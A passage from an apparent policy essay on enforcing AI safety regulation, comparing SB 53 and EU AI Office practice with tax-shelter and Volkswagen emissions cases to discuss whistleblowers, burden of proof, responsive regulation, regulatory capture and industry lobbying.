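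SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation but offers no reward, and its sponsors dropped protection for contractors during negotiations. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people within the company, but does not mention private evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had allegedly shared confidential information with outside evaluators, according to reporting relayed in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. A statute could avoid such disputes by naming approved evaluators as lawful recipients.

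Companies seldom design complicated structures alone, so regulators can also pursue their advisers and suppliers. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted to helping wealthy clients evade $2.5 billion in tax. It paid $456 million and closed its practice for wealthy individuals. The law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist closed in 2007 after agreeing to pay $76 million over its own tax shelters. The engineering company IAV pleaded guilty to helping Volkswagen with its emissions-cheating software and paid $35 million. An AI law could impose similar liability on a cloud provider or law firm that knowingly helped a developer hide a training run. If the law also covered unknowing help, lawyers might refuse to give honest advice about where the limit lies.

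Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than any of these measures. Cowx and Kerr found that tax avoidance fell most where taxpayers bore that burden. Volkswagen confessed only when it faced losing approval for its next models. Until then, regulators had to explain the emissions themselves, whereas a company seeking approval has to satisfy the regulator.

The same change would alter OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. The lack of a definitive test for long-range autonomy helps OpenAI if the state must prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had it, but hurts OpenAI if the company must show before release that the model lacked it. Prosecutors should still have to prove a criminal charge, but a licensing authority can reasonably put the burden of proof on the developer.

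### Persuasion, escalation and capture

A handful of frontier developers will deal with the same officials for years. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a pyramid of enforcement for such relationships. Officials start at the base with advice and persuasion, then move up through warnings and civil penalties to prosecution, and finally to suspending or revoking a licence. They move back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works best when everyone knows the regulator can impose the sanctions at the top.

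The EU has roughly followed this pattern. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. Formal requests followed, and the Commission then spoke publicly about recalls. California moved faster, from an investigation in September to a lawsuit in November.

Starting with persuasion saves staff time, preserves goodwill, and lets the regulator learn things that a hostile company would withhold. This suits a late safety report but is a poor response to a developer about to cross a red line, because the first breach may do irreversible harm. Braithwaite treats starting with persuasion as a presumption that officials can set aside. A statute could expressly set it aside by letting officials halt a suspicious run first and discuss it afterwards.

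Close relationships also carry a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Officials depend on companies for information and may hope to work for them. European researchers had reported by 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but a European Parliament inquiry found in 2017 that authorities had failed to look for defeat devices. American regulators exposed Volkswagen instead. The inquiry did not show that capture caused the European failure, but national authorities had a car industry to protect.

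Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the power to take a company to court. The researchers who tested the Jetta could buy or borrow one, but an outside group would need a legal right of access to test an unreleased AI model. The AI Office accepts complaints from anyone, but a complainant must still rely on what the developer has made public.

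### Changing the rule

A company that dislikes a rule can also try to change it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the earlier example, the lower penalty cancels a head start of 43 minutes instead of about seven hours. Legislators also made summaries of internal risk assessments confidential.

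OpenAI opposed that law in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirement could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. A stricter law can therefore serve a company's interests, so officials have to judge the proposal on its merits.

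Companies have even more influence over codes they help write. Developers helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated an early version of the nonbinding safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House, according to reporting relayed by Duball. Developers' expertise can make a code practical, but under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework and can benefit from unclear wording, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy illustrates. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks so that developers would gain nothing from vagueness.

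When regulators postpone a rule, companies avoid it for a time without having to find a way around it. In 2026 the EU delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The delay had practical causes, as technical standards were late and by March only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for market supervision. But it also benefited companies that had not prepared.

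Car manufacturers won a similar concession soon after the Volkswagen scandal. In October 2015 EU governments agreed to a new road test for emissions, but allowed new diesel models to emit up to 2.1 times the legal limit until 2020. Lawmakers can make such concessions harder to win by setting a ban's start date in the statute and writing the ban so that it can apply before technical standards are ready.
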